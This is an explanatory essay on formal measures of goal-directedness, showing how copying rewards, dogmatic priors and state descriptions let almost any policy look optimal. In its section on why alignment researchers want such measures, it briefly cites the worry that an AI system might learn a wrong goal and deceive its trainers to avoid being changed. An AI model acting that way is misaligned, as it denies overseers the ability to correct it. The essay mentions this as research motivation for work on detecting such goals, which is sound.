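# Measuring goal-directedness when every policy is optimal for some reward

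## What does a goal-directedness measure try to capture?

Goal-directedness is the extent to which the pursuit of a goal explains what a system does. A chess program that keeps steering towards checkmate seems to have a lot of it, while a stone rolling down a hill seems to have none. A goal-directedness measure is a formula or procedure that takes a system's behaviour as input and gives a score for how goal-directed it is. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed several over the past decade and tested most of them in very small simulated worlds. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, and the idea of what a goal is comes mostly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

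### A world with two cells

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of landing in each possible next state. The "Markov" assumption is that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The two states are a high and a low battery, and the actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (on a low battery) go back and recharge.

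An even simpler MDP is useful for thinking about goals. It has two cells, A and B, and a system that starts in one of them. At each step, the system chooses to stay or switch to the other cell, and its chosen action always succeeds.

A policy is a rule that fixes an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. With two moves available in each of two cells, there are exactly four deterministic policies, meaning policies that leave nothing to chance:

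| Policy | Move in A | Move in B | Path from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | stay | switch | B, A, A, A, … |
| Go to B | switch | stay | B, B, B, B, … |
| Stay put | stay | stay | B, B, B, B, … |
| Always switch | switch | switch | B, A, B, A, … |

Of the four policies, "go to A" and "go to B" look the most purposeful. A system following "go to A" ends up in A from either cell, and it returns if someone carries it back to B. "Always switch" looks more like a pendulum. "Stay put" is harder to classify, because a sentry and a paperweight both stay put, and the behaviour alone gives no reason to favour the sentry. As the last column shows, a system that starts in B traces the same path under "go to B" as under "stay put", so an observer can tell the two apart only by finding out what the system does in A.

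To put "heading for A" into mathematics, one adds a reward function, which gives a number to each state or step. Let it be 1 for every step the system spends in A and 0 for every step in B. A utility function gives a number to a whole course of events, and the usual choice is to add up the rewards. In a world that never ends, though, the plain sum runs off to infinity for "go to A" and "always switch" alike, which makes it useless for comparing them. The usual remedy is discounting: multiply the reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^*t*, where γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The utility of a run is then

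r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the cell the system is standing in now. Take γ = 0.9. A system that starts in A and follows "go to A" collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it starts in B it misses the first reward and collects 9. "Always switch" from A collects only on every other step, which comes to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3.

| Policy | Utility from A | Utility from B | Average |
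|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always switch | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5 |
| Go to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A policy is optimal for a reward if no other policy earns more, and uniquely optimal if every other policy earns less. "Go to A" is uniquely optimal here if the system can start in either cell. If it could only start in A, staying put would do just as well. "Stay put" and "always switch" earn an average of 5, the same as tossing a coin at every step, so they are no better than chance at collecting this reward.

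Discounting keeps sums finite and also favours speed. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot in a maze that gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discount. The robot doesn't get better at escaping, and the student has to work out why. The reason is probably that a quick escape and a very slow one both add up to 1. With any discount factor γ below 1, the earlier escape is worth more.

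Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. One can doubt this, but measures of goal-directedness mostly rely on it. A reinforcement learning engineer starts with a reward and looks for a policy, whereas someone measuring goal-directedness already has the policy and wants to know whether some reward explains it.

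### The intentional stance

To define when a reward "makes sense of" a policy, most of the measures start from Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could work from the physics of the circuits (the physical stance) or from the program and what each part is for (the design stance), but the best chess computers were already too complicated for either. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine will make the most rational move available, given the aim of winning and the information it has. People take this stance all the time. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing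 anything about mouse brains.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) later spelled out the procedure. We first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. Then we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. If the predictions reliably come true, the thing is an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (Dennett, *Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

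In the two-cell world, an observer of "go to A" can predict the move in both cells by supposing that the system wants to be in A and knows which cell it is in. With two cells, this is only slightly simpler than listing the moves, but on a floor of a hundred cells the same supposition narrows down the move in every cell.

This idea appeals to people who want a number because they can measure predictive success without examining the system's internals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) adopt it almost directly in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They define a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimises that function predicts it well. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares those predictions with random guessing. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, likewise look for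 policies that can be described well as having a goal.

Doing well at a task is different from trying to do it. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese as much as any other mouse and still fail to find it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) say that task performance is arguably a better measure of capability than of goal-directedness. They use subtasks to estimate what a language model can do, then score how far it uses those abilities towards the goal it has been given. The difference between ability and effort doesn't show up in the two-cell world, because "stay" and "switch" are equally easy.

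In 1971 Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, which seems to make goals a matter of opinion. In 1981 he discouraged that reading, saying that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, still conclude that goal-directedness cannot claim to be an objective measure, and that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. One of their objections concerns how finely to describe a goal, such as whether a tennis player is trying to win the match or to win it by a certain margin.

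The two positions are probably closer than they sound. Once a researcher has written down the model, including the list of goals the system might have, the fit is as objective as any other statistic. But the list is a choice, and two researchers who choose differently can give the same policy different scores, so Rajcic and Søgaard seem at least partly right.

### Which goal, or how much of one?

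The existing field of inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Given the policy "go to A", such a method might return a reward that is higher in A than in B. Later versions allow for noise and mistakes in the behaviour, but they still output a reward function. The method assumes that there is a goal and infers what it is.

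Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that inferring a person's intentions from their actions does not tell us whether to treat a system as an agent in the first place. Their method therefore gives a probability that the system is an agent rather than a "device", their word for something described directly by a rule from inputs to outputs. MacDermott and colleagues similarly distinguish inverse reinforcement learning, which infers which goal a system is optimising, from their measure of the extent to which it is optimising any goal at all.

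We may want to know whether a system has a certain kind of goal without working out exactly what the goal is. In the paper's example, we might suspect that a content recommender, the software that picks what a user sees next, is trying to influence its users' preferences, but have no clear idea in what way. A goal-directedness measure is meant to help us assess whether it has a goal of this general kind. To find out which way it is trying to shift preferences, we would use inverse reinforcement learning.

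In practice, it is hard to separate how goal-directed a system is from what its goal is. If nobody knows the goal, a natural way to measure goal-directedness is to search many candidate goals for the one that best predicts the system's behavior, much as inverse reinforcement learning does, and then report how well it predicts. The search identifies a goal only as a by-product. But the score depends on which candidates were included, so a researcher who only wants to know how goal-directed the system is still has to decide what could count as a goal.

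### Why alignment researchers want the number

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what people intend, and many of their worries presuppose a positive answer to the second question. As Xu and Rivera argue, a system has to behave in a coherent, goal-directed way before it can pursue an unintended goal. They worry most about a system that learns the wrong goal and then deceives its trainers to keep them from changing it. Rajcic and Søgaard, though sceptical, accept that detecting goals that might otherwise go unnoticed is a key aim of the field. Everitt and colleagues suggest more routine uses: developers could train towards a higher score if they want more autonomous systems, or monitor the score because such systems carry risks. Some prominent researchers want to build AI that is deliberately not an agent, and they will need a way to check that they have succeeded.

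A gridworld is a simulated floor of square cells across which a system moves one step at a time. It is useful here because standard algorithms can compute the optimal policy exactly, so researchers know the right moves in every cell and can grade each step the system takes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, this way on grids from 7 to 15 cells wide. They let the model see the whole grid to rule out poor memory or wrong guesses about anything hidden as explanations for bad moves.

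Knowing the right moves makes it possible to detect behaviour that success rates alone would miss. In one variant of the task, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The key seems to have attracted the model, though it is hard to say whether as a second goal or just a distraction.

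The drawback of this control is that the worlds are very simple. Xu and Rivera make the fair complaint that researchers have usually tested earlier definitions of goal-directedness only in such worlds, and that the definitions are hard to compute in realistic ones. MacDermott and colleagues also note that a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see that a policy is not random, so a small world offers less evidence. Still, a general definition should give sensible results even in a two-cell world, where anyone can check them by hand.

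Dennett discusses a silly verdict of just this kind in *True Believers*, using the example of the lectern in the lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all else to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett remarks that if this makes the lectern an intentional system, then anything is one. He disqualifies it because we already knew what the lectern was going to do and tailored the belief and desire to fit, so ascribing them gave us no predictive power we didn't have before.

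A useful measure has to produce that sort of verdict by calculation, so it must give some policies low scores. One requirement MacDermott and colleagues set is that a policy that chooses its actions completely at random should get the minimum score, which is zero under their measure. Coin-tossing is the easy case, because "stay put" and "always switch" are as regular as "go to A". A measure that gave all four policies the same top score would not help anyone work out which of them has a goal.

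## Why is every policy optimal for some reward?

A measure that accepts any reward function as a possible goal will give all four policies in the two-cell world the top score. For each policy, we can write a reward function that gives the system reward for doing whatever it already does, so no other policy can do better. This reward function can be written in one line for any MDP.

### The copying reward

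Take any deterministic policy π, and write π(*s*) for the action it takes in state *s*. The copying reward for π is

R_π(*s*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*s*), and 0 otherwise.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a reward that is 1 at each step where the system follows π and 0 at any other step. Since 1 is the maximum at each step, no policy can beat the total for following π, which is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A system that departs from π at step *t* loses γ^*t* and can't make up the loss later, because following π already earns the maximum at every later step. So π is optimal, and any policy that departs from it at a step it actually reaches earns less.

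For "always switch", the copying reward pays 1 for every switch and 0 for every stay, in both cells. With γ = 0.9 as before, the four policies earn:

| Policy | Utility from A | Utility from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go to A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward was for being in A, "always switch" did no better than flipping a coin. When the reward is for switching, the coin earns 5 and "always switch" earns 10, so the pendulum, which always switches, counts as a perfect agent whose goal is to switch. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes the same point with a creature that just twitches. Under some utility function, twitching is the best thing it could do.

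As with the reward for being in A, the optimal policy is unique only if the system can find itself in every state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that changing what a policy does in a state it never reaches doesn't change the reward it receives.

Skalse and colleagues also give a version for policies that involve chance. Their reward is 0 for any action the policy sometimes takes in that state and −1 for any action it never takes. For a deterministic policy, this is the copying reward minus 1. For a coin-tosser, which sometimes takes every action, the reward is 0 everywhere, so every other policy does equally well. No reward on states and actions can make the coin-tosser the only optimal policy. If an optimal policy mixes two actions in a state, the two must be equally good there, because otherwise dropping the worse one would earn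 more. A policy that always took one of them would then earn just as much. A measure can therefore meet MacDermott and colleagues' requirement that random choice score zero and still give the maximum score to every deterministic policy.

A policy with memory needs a reward that can depend on the history, meaning the full record of cells and moves so far. For example, a system in the two-cell world might stay for two steps, switch on the third, and repeat. In A it sometimes stays and sometimes switches, so no rule based only on the current cell describes it. The reward can be 1 for switching when the last two moves were both stays, 1 for staying at any other time, and 0 otherwise. The system again gets 1 at every step, and the same proof applies. Alternatively, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, one can include the history in the state, so that "in A, having just stayed twice" becomes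 a separate state.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose training AI systems on rewards learned from people's feedback. This can work only if some reward produces the behaviour people want. They argue that if any history of good behaviour exists, then so does such a reward, as long as rewards can depend on histories. This is reassuring for an engineer, but it also means that finding a reward that fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system has a goal, since some reward was certain to fit.

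The copying reward is given at the moment of acting, so the proof doesn't depend on the MDP's transition probabilities, and the system has no reason to look ahead. Nobody could write down the reward without first knowing the policy. Dennett's lectern has the same defect, because its wish to stay where it is was chosen to match its behavior.

A reward can put any deterministic policy at the top, but it can't produce every ranking of the others. Skalse and colleagues showed this in a world equivalent to the two-cell one, with a discount rate of 0.5. Four policies can stand in 24 strict orders, and rewards can produce only half of them. For example, no reward ranks both "go to A" and "go to B" above both "stay put" and "always switch". The average utilities of the two "go to" policies always add up to 1.5 times that of "stay put" plus 0.5 times that of "always switch", so they can't both exceed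 the other two. Someone who knew how a system ranked the policies it doesn't follow might therefore find that no reward fits its ranking, but a researcher usually knows only the policy it does follow.

### Constant rewards

An even simpler way to make a policy optimal is to give the same reward whatever happens. If the reward is 0 at every step, every policy gets a total reward of 0, so all of them are optimal.

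The constant reward and the copying reward each make "optimal for some reward" an empty description, but they fail as explanations in opposite ways. The constant reward fits "always switch", "stay put" and the coin equally well, so an observer who ascribes it to a system can't use it to predict any move. An observer who ascribes the copying reward for "always switch" can predict every move, because that reward excludes every other policy. If we judged explanations only by how well they predict once the goal has been filled in, the copying reward would be perfect.

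Requiring the reward to take at least two different values excludes the constant reward but not the copying reward, which takes the values 0 and 1. Requiring the policy to be uniquely optimal doesn't exclude the copying reward either, because the policy is uniquely optimal under that reward.

Requiring a reward to be non-constant doesn't exclude every empty reward. Suppose the reward in the two-cell world is −1 for leaving A, 0.9 for returning to A, −0.1 for each step of staying in A, and 0 for staying in B. It takes four different values, yet with γ = 0.9, every policy has a total discounted reward of −1 starting from A and 0 starting from B. For example, staying in A forever gives −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, while moving to B and staying there gives −1 at once and 0 afterwards. The differences cancel out over any run, so this reward is as uninformative as a constant one. Skalse and colleagues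 avoid the problem by defining a reward as trivial when all policies have the same value under it. A researcher who wants to exclude empty rewards should probably use their definition, though it doesn't exclude copying rewards either.

### Strange beliefs

Dennett's procedure ascribes beliefs as well as desires, and an observer can make a policy look optimal by choosing convenient beliefs just as easily as by choosing convenient desires. Suppose a system gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in either cell, but believes that if it ever stays put, the floor will give way and it will never get any reward again. A system with that belief always switches cells. Its desire is ordinary, and only the belief explains the switching. Because the system never stays put, it never gets evidence against the belief.

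Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this idea into a theorem about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed earlier. AIXI starts with some degree of belief in every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates those beliefs on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The initial degrees of belief (the prior) depend on a choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy π, there is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as the expected future reward from π stays above some small amount ε.

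The construction mixes an ordinary prior, ξ, with an environment, ν, that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ. While the agent follows π, both make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent continues to assign probability 1/(1 + ε) to ν and ε/(1 + ε) to ξ.

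We can scale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, it gets 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). This is less than ε, so following π is the only optimal choice whenever the expected value of doing so is more than ε. If the agent has a finite lifetime, we can choose ε small enough that this condition always holds, which makes any policy the only optimal one on the histories it produces.

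Leike and Hutter also show that an agent's beliefs, like a constant reward, can make every policy optimal. Under their "indifference prior", an agent with a finite lifetime expects the same results whatever it does. Roughly, the prior scrambles the agent's actions with a random string before they reach the environment. They concede that the programming language behind the prior is unnatural, since its shortest program has to be longer than the agent's lifetime.

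The dogmatic prior gives some probability to every computable environment, including the ones where departing from π is harmless. The agent still follows π because it has no reason to test whether it is in one of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and mentions exploration as a way to alleviate it. With Thompson sampling, for example, an agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that one were real, so it eventually departs from π.

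That helps someone building an agent, but an observer explaining a finished policy can't add exploration to it. The observer can still suppose that the system expects a terrible outcome from every action it never takes. Researchers working with gridworlds mostly deal with this by assuming that the system knows its world. Arghal and colleagues made this assumption more realistic by letting their language model see the whole grid.

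### Strange planners

Even with the beliefs settled, we still have to explain how a system gets from its reward to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for a function that takes in a reward and outputs a policy. They ask whether an AI system could work out what a person wants by watching their behavior, given that people are not perfectly rational. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the AI system already knows the person's entire policy and the environment. It then has to split the policy into a planner *p* and a reward *R* such that *p*(*R*) is the policy.

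There are far too many ways to do it. For any policy and any reward at all, some planner connects them, namely the one that ignores its input and always puts out that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three pairs that they call degenerate. In the two-cell world, they give these accounts of "always switch":

| Planner | Reward | What it amounts to for "always switch" |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: puts out the same policy for every reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing and switches anyway |
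| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copying reward | It likes switching and does what it likes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus the copying reward | It hates switching and does what it hates |

The proof follows from reading along the rows. The indifferent planner outputs "always switch" by definition. The greedy planner chooses the action with reward 1, which is switching. The anti-greedy planner chooses the action with reward −1, which is also switching. Watching the system for longer can't distinguish these accounts, because they predict the same move in every cell. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a preference for simple explanations doesn't identify the true account either, which matters for penalties on complicated rewards.

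They conclude that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't come from observing the behaviour. Measures of goal-directedness typically start with one such assumption, that the system optimises its reward, perhaps with some noise. This excludes the system that has no preferences and the one that acts against its preferences, but not the greedy planner with the copying reward. Greedy planning usually works poorly because it ignores the future, but when the maximum reward is available at every step, the greedy choice is also optimal. The copying reward therefore still fits the behaviour even if a researcher assumes perfect knowledge and perfect rationality.

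### One reward in many worlds

The remaining option is to restrict the reward itself, but a recent theorem suggests that no restriction of the kind that allows only state-based rewards can work by itself. That restriction is the obvious one to try because the copying reward depends on the system's actions, while state-based rewards depend only on the system's state.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study environments with *n* states and *m* actions. They fix a single state-based reward, which can be anything that isn't the same in every state. Then they draw the environment at random, so that for each state and action, every possible set of probabilities for the next state is equally likely. A deterministic policy without memory picks one of *m* actions in each of the *n* states, so there are *m*^*n*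 such policies. Harwood and colleagues prove that each of these policies is uniquely optimal in an equal share of the environments.

The proof rests on a symmetry that the two-cell world illustrates. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, and the system moves by pressing one of two buttons, "stay" or "switch". In the ordinary world, the uniquely optimal policy is to press "stay" in A and "switch" in B. If we swap the buttons' effects in A, "switch" keeps the system in A and "stay" sends it to B. A system that always presses "switch" then goes to A and remains there. That policy, which made the system swing between the cells like a pendulum in the ordinary world, is now uniquely optimal for the same reward.

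The same method works for any two policies in any environment. Wherever they choose different actions, we swap the effects of those two actions. The first policy then has the same probabilities of moving between states in the new environment as the second had in the old one, so if the second was optimal before, the first is optimal now. Doing the swap twice restores the original environment, and the swap doesn't stretch or shrink the space of environments. So the set of environments where the first policy is optimal has the same volume as the set where the second is optimal.

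The equal shares are exactly 1/*m*^*n* only if ties are negligible. Harwood and colleagues prove that ties are negligible by showing that the difference in utility between two policies is an analytic (very smooth) function of the transition probabilities and is not zero everywhere. Such a function can be zero only on a set of volume zero. The result holds for discounted rewards, for rewards averaged over all time, and for total rewards over any fixed number of steps greater than one.

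With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies, and each is uniquely optimal in about one environment in a million. Knowing which policy is optimal for the given reward therefore narrows down the environment by a factor of about a million, or *n* log₂ *m* = 10 × 2 = 20 bits. Harwood and colleagues, who study world models, want this figure because it measures how much information about its environment a successful policy must contain.

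The paper doesn't discuss goal-directedness or draw this conclusion, but its theorem seems to imply that restricting the rewards doesn't help measure goal-directedness unless the environment is also fixed. Even if only one reward is allowed, every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal in some environment, and no policy is favoured over any other. "Always switch" could be pursuing A just as well as "go to A" could, until someone specifies how the buttons work.

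An observer who may ascribe any beliefs to the system can in effect choose the environment. The observer can then explain "always switch" by saying that the system wants to be in A but has a false belief about the buttons there. This explanation doesn't need a collapsing floor, but the false belief is easier to disprove than the dogmatic one, because the system would discover the mistake the first time it pressed "switch" in A and landed in B.

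The theorem covers only deterministic policies without memory, in worlds where the system can see exactly which state it is in. Harwood and colleagues leave action-dependent rewards to future work. They extend the theorem beyond the uniform distribution, but only to distributions that stay the same when one relabels the actions. The gridworlds researchers use don't meet this condition, because "north" means north in every cell, and swapping it with "south" in just one cell would no longer give an ordinary grid. In a single known grid, every transition is fixed, and restricting rewards to state-based ones can exclude some policies.

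## What is ruled out when rewards may depend only on states?

If we allow only state-based rewards in the two-cell world, "go to A" and "go to B" can each still be the only optimal policy, but "stay put" and "always switch" can't. Some regular policies therefore now get a low score. But this result depends on how we describe the states. With a slightly longer description, each of the four policies can be the only optimal one.

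### Two cells and two numbers

A state-based reward in this world consists of two numbers: *a* for each step in A and *b* for each step in B. We can think of *b* as a basic wage for every step and *a* − *b* as a bonus for the steps in A, or a fine if it is negative. The total is then

utility = *b*/(1 − γ) + (*a* − *b*) × (discounted time in A)

The discounted time in A is the sum we calculated when the reward was 1 in A and 0 in B. With γ = 0.9, and averaging over the two starting cells, the four policies earn:

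| Policy | Average utility | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 10*b* + 9.5(*a* − *b*) | *a* ≥ *b* |
| Stay put | 10*b* + 5(*a* − *b*) | *a* = *b* |
| Always switch | 10*b* + 5(*a* − *b*) | *a* = *b* |
| Go to B | 10*b* + 0.5(*a* − *b*) | *a* ≤ *b* |

"Stay put" and "always switch" score exactly halfway between the best and worst policies at any discount rate. They are optimal only if both cells give the same reward, in which case every policy is optimal. So the restriction excludes half of the policies.

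As before, "stay put" is excluded only if the system can start in either cell. "Always switch" is excluded wherever the system starts, because it keeps leaving the better cell.

The fraction is one half only when there are two cells. Suppose there are ten, and the system can move from any cell to any cell, including the one it is in. There are then 10¹⁰ deterministic policies. Only ten of them, those that always go to one particular cell, are uniquely optimal for some state-based reward. But if we allow ties and require only that the reward not be constant, nearly every policy is optimal for some reward. For example, if nine cells have reward 1 and the tenth has reward 0, any policy that never moves to the tenth cell is optimal, even if it moves aimlessly among the others. The only policies that are not optimal for any such reward are those that move to every one of the ten cells from somewhere.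 There are 10! = 3,628,800 of these, or about 0.04% of the total. In larger worlds, then, most policies are ruled out only if we require unique optimality.

In the two-cell world, allowing rewards on transitions, which depend on the current state and the next one, removes the whole restriction. The system can get from A to B only by switching, so a reward for moving from A to B is a reward for switching in A, and the copying reward is allowed again.

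### Reward only at the end

A stricter rule allows reward only at the end. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) work out what this excludes. Coherence theorems describe what a system's choices must look like for some utility function to explain them. Theirs concerns a deterministic MDP that stops at a fixed time *T*. Each final state has a value, and the policy may depend on the time as well as the state.

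The value of being in state *S* at time *t* is then the best final value the system can still reach:

V[*S*, *t*] = max V[*S*′, *t* + 1], taken over the states *S*′ it can reach in one step.

This is the Bellman equation without its usual term for immediate reward. The Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest value.

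On the last move of "always switch", if the system is in A, it moves to B although it could have stayed, so B must be worth at least as much as A. If it is in B, it moves to A, so A must be worth at least as much as B, and the two values must be equal. The same argument applies to "stay put", and Wentworth and Lorell use a policy of always staying as their example. If every state is within reach and the system always stays where it is, every state must be tied for best.

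The theorem generalises this. Suppose X and Y can both be reached from each of two states, and the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal value at that time. Each of those values equals the value of the final state the policy then reaches, so those two final states must also have equal value. These equalities are transitive, so if they connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if every final state has the same value.

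The converse also holds. If the links leave at least two groups of final states, we can rank the groups by the policy's choices between them. The ranking can't be circular, because circular preferences would have forced those groups to tie. Assigning higher values to higher-ranked groups then gives non-uniform values for which the policy is optimal.

Wentworth and Lorell exclude uniform values, which are the equivalent of a constant reward when only the final state counts. As the ten-cell world showed, this condition is weak in a large world, because it requires only two final states to differ in value and all the others can be valued equally.

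End-only reward also permits some behavior that discounting rules out. In the two-cell world, the system can reach the better cell in a single step, so both cells are equally valuable before the last move. A system that swings back and forth 99 times and then goes to A is therefore optimal for a final reward in A. With discounted rewards for being in A, the same behavior would be suboptimal because it delays settling there.

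Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that much depends on the absence of earlier rewards. If we can freely choose rewards for earlier steps, a large enough copying reward makes any policy optimal again. They compare this to electric fields. Suitably placed charges can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in a vacuum, away from the charges. In their view, coherence is nontrivial for a system steering towards something far in the future. The complaint that anything maximises some utility function misses this, they argue, because coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff".

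The theorem extends to policies that are only nearly optimal. If a policy comes within ε of the best achievable value, an inconsistent preference between two states means their values differ by at most about ε. A researcher could use this bound to grade policies instead of just passing or failing them. Uncertainty about the current state is a more serious problem. According to Wentworth and Lorell, it breaks the proof, because a system that can't see which state it is in can't choose based on that state's value.

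Combining end-only reward with discounting removes the dawdling. The system receives reward only in terminal states, where the run stops, but it can reach them at any time. In a corridor of five cells with an exit at each end, a system that moves one cell left or right at each step has 2⁵ = 32 deterministic policies. A policy is uniquely optimal for some pair of exit rewards only if it goes left from every cell up to some point and right from every cell beyond it. There are six such policies, including the two that always use the same exit. Going right from the second cell and left from the third is inconsistent, and a system that does so moves back and forth between those cells without ever reaching an exit.

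### A longer description of the state

All of these results take the list of states as given. Suppose we add the system's last move to the description, so that the two-cell world has four states: in A having just stayed, in A having just switched, and the same for B. The floor and the buttons are exactly as before. Every one of the original policies is now uniquely optimal for a state-based reward:

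| Policy | States that pay 1 (the others pay 0) |
|---|---|
| Go to A | in A, whatever the last move |
| Go to B | in B, whatever the last move |
| Stay put | just stayed, in either cell |
| Always switch | just switched, in either cell |

These are the copying rewards, given one step late. They work because the current cell and the last move together determine which cell the system came from, and therefore whether it made the move the policy prescribes there.

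In the new world, a policy can respond to the last move as well as the cell. This makes 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies, of which only the original four can be uniquely optimal. The restriction therefore excludes, for example, a system that stays after every switch and switches after every stay. Including the last two moves in the description would readmit that policy. Each extension readmits the policies that the previous description could express, and if the state includes the whole history, the restriction excludes nothing.

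In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a reader gave the example of a house with two prize rooms and two doors. If only the final room counts, a system that goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door has an inconsistent preference. If the final state also records which way the system came in, a bonus for having walked straight ahead makes the same behaviour optimal. The theorem requires two routes to lead to the same state, which never happens when each state contains its own history. The researcher Steven Byrnes added that the theorem becomes empty when the system always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same state. Any path is then the best way to reach the state where it ends.

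*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of training methods, sets out the standard way to treat text generation by a language model as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition appends that token, so two different texts never lead to the same state. In the common training set-up, a reward model gives one score to the complete response, so the reward comes only at the end. Even this restriction rules out no deterministic policy here. For example, if a model always picks its most probable token, and each finished text loses one point for every token that differs from the model's choice at that position, then the model's continuation is the only optimal one from any starting text.

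Most language models pick tokens with some randomness, and no ordinary reward can make a random policy uniquely optimal. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use the "soft" objective common in language-model training, which adds a bonus for unpredictable choices. They conclude that a language model is always optimal in this sense for some reward, though they warn that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. In the simplest case, one such reward is the log of the probability the model already gives each token, multiplied by the weight on the bonus. This is the copying reward for a random policy. It also counts as state-based, because appending the token produces the next state.

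State-based rewards can rule out any policy for a language model only if the model's situation is described more coarsely than by its text. For example, the gridworld tests of GPT-OSS-20B used the model's position on the grid to grade its moves.

### Is there a right description?

A defender of the restriction can reply that the state description should not include the last move. In the two-cell world, the current cell is enough to satisfy the Markov assumption, so the description should include nothing else. This rule is not ad hoc, and it gives a definite answer in any small world whose dynamics we know.

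It does much less outside such worlds, where nearly everything a system does leaves a trace that can affect what happens later. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the states are the three cities, the traveller has thrown away $150. But the traveller who comes back is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. No one ever returns to exactly the same state, so no series of real choices can prove an inconsistency. We could ignore the memories, but Ngo gives a good reason to count them. Otherwise, going from a good place to a bad one and back to learn something would look irrational. (Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions used in the post, though not in its broad thrust.)

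Byrnes regards this as a technicality. In principle, a wish never to use one's little finger could be rewritten as an extremely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050. But as far as anyone can measure, different courses of action can lead to the same state. Someone who cares about what a ledger contains in 2050 can do anything for 25 years and then break in and change it. Another reply in the same discussion adds that an MDP assumes a system that observes the complete state, and no real system observes every molecule.

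That seems right, but the restriction then applies to a simplified description that somebody has to choose. When one participant made a similar point, Wentworth answered that the theorem needs no notion of which resources matter, only a notion of space and time in which some things are far away. The participant replied that everything is still an optimiser relative to some way of encoding the world. Distance excludes rewards given at the moment of acting, but not a reward for a distant record of how the system acted. The four-state version of the two-cell world contains such a record, one step long. To exclude such a reward, we have to say which features of the distant state may count, and that amounts to choosing target variables.

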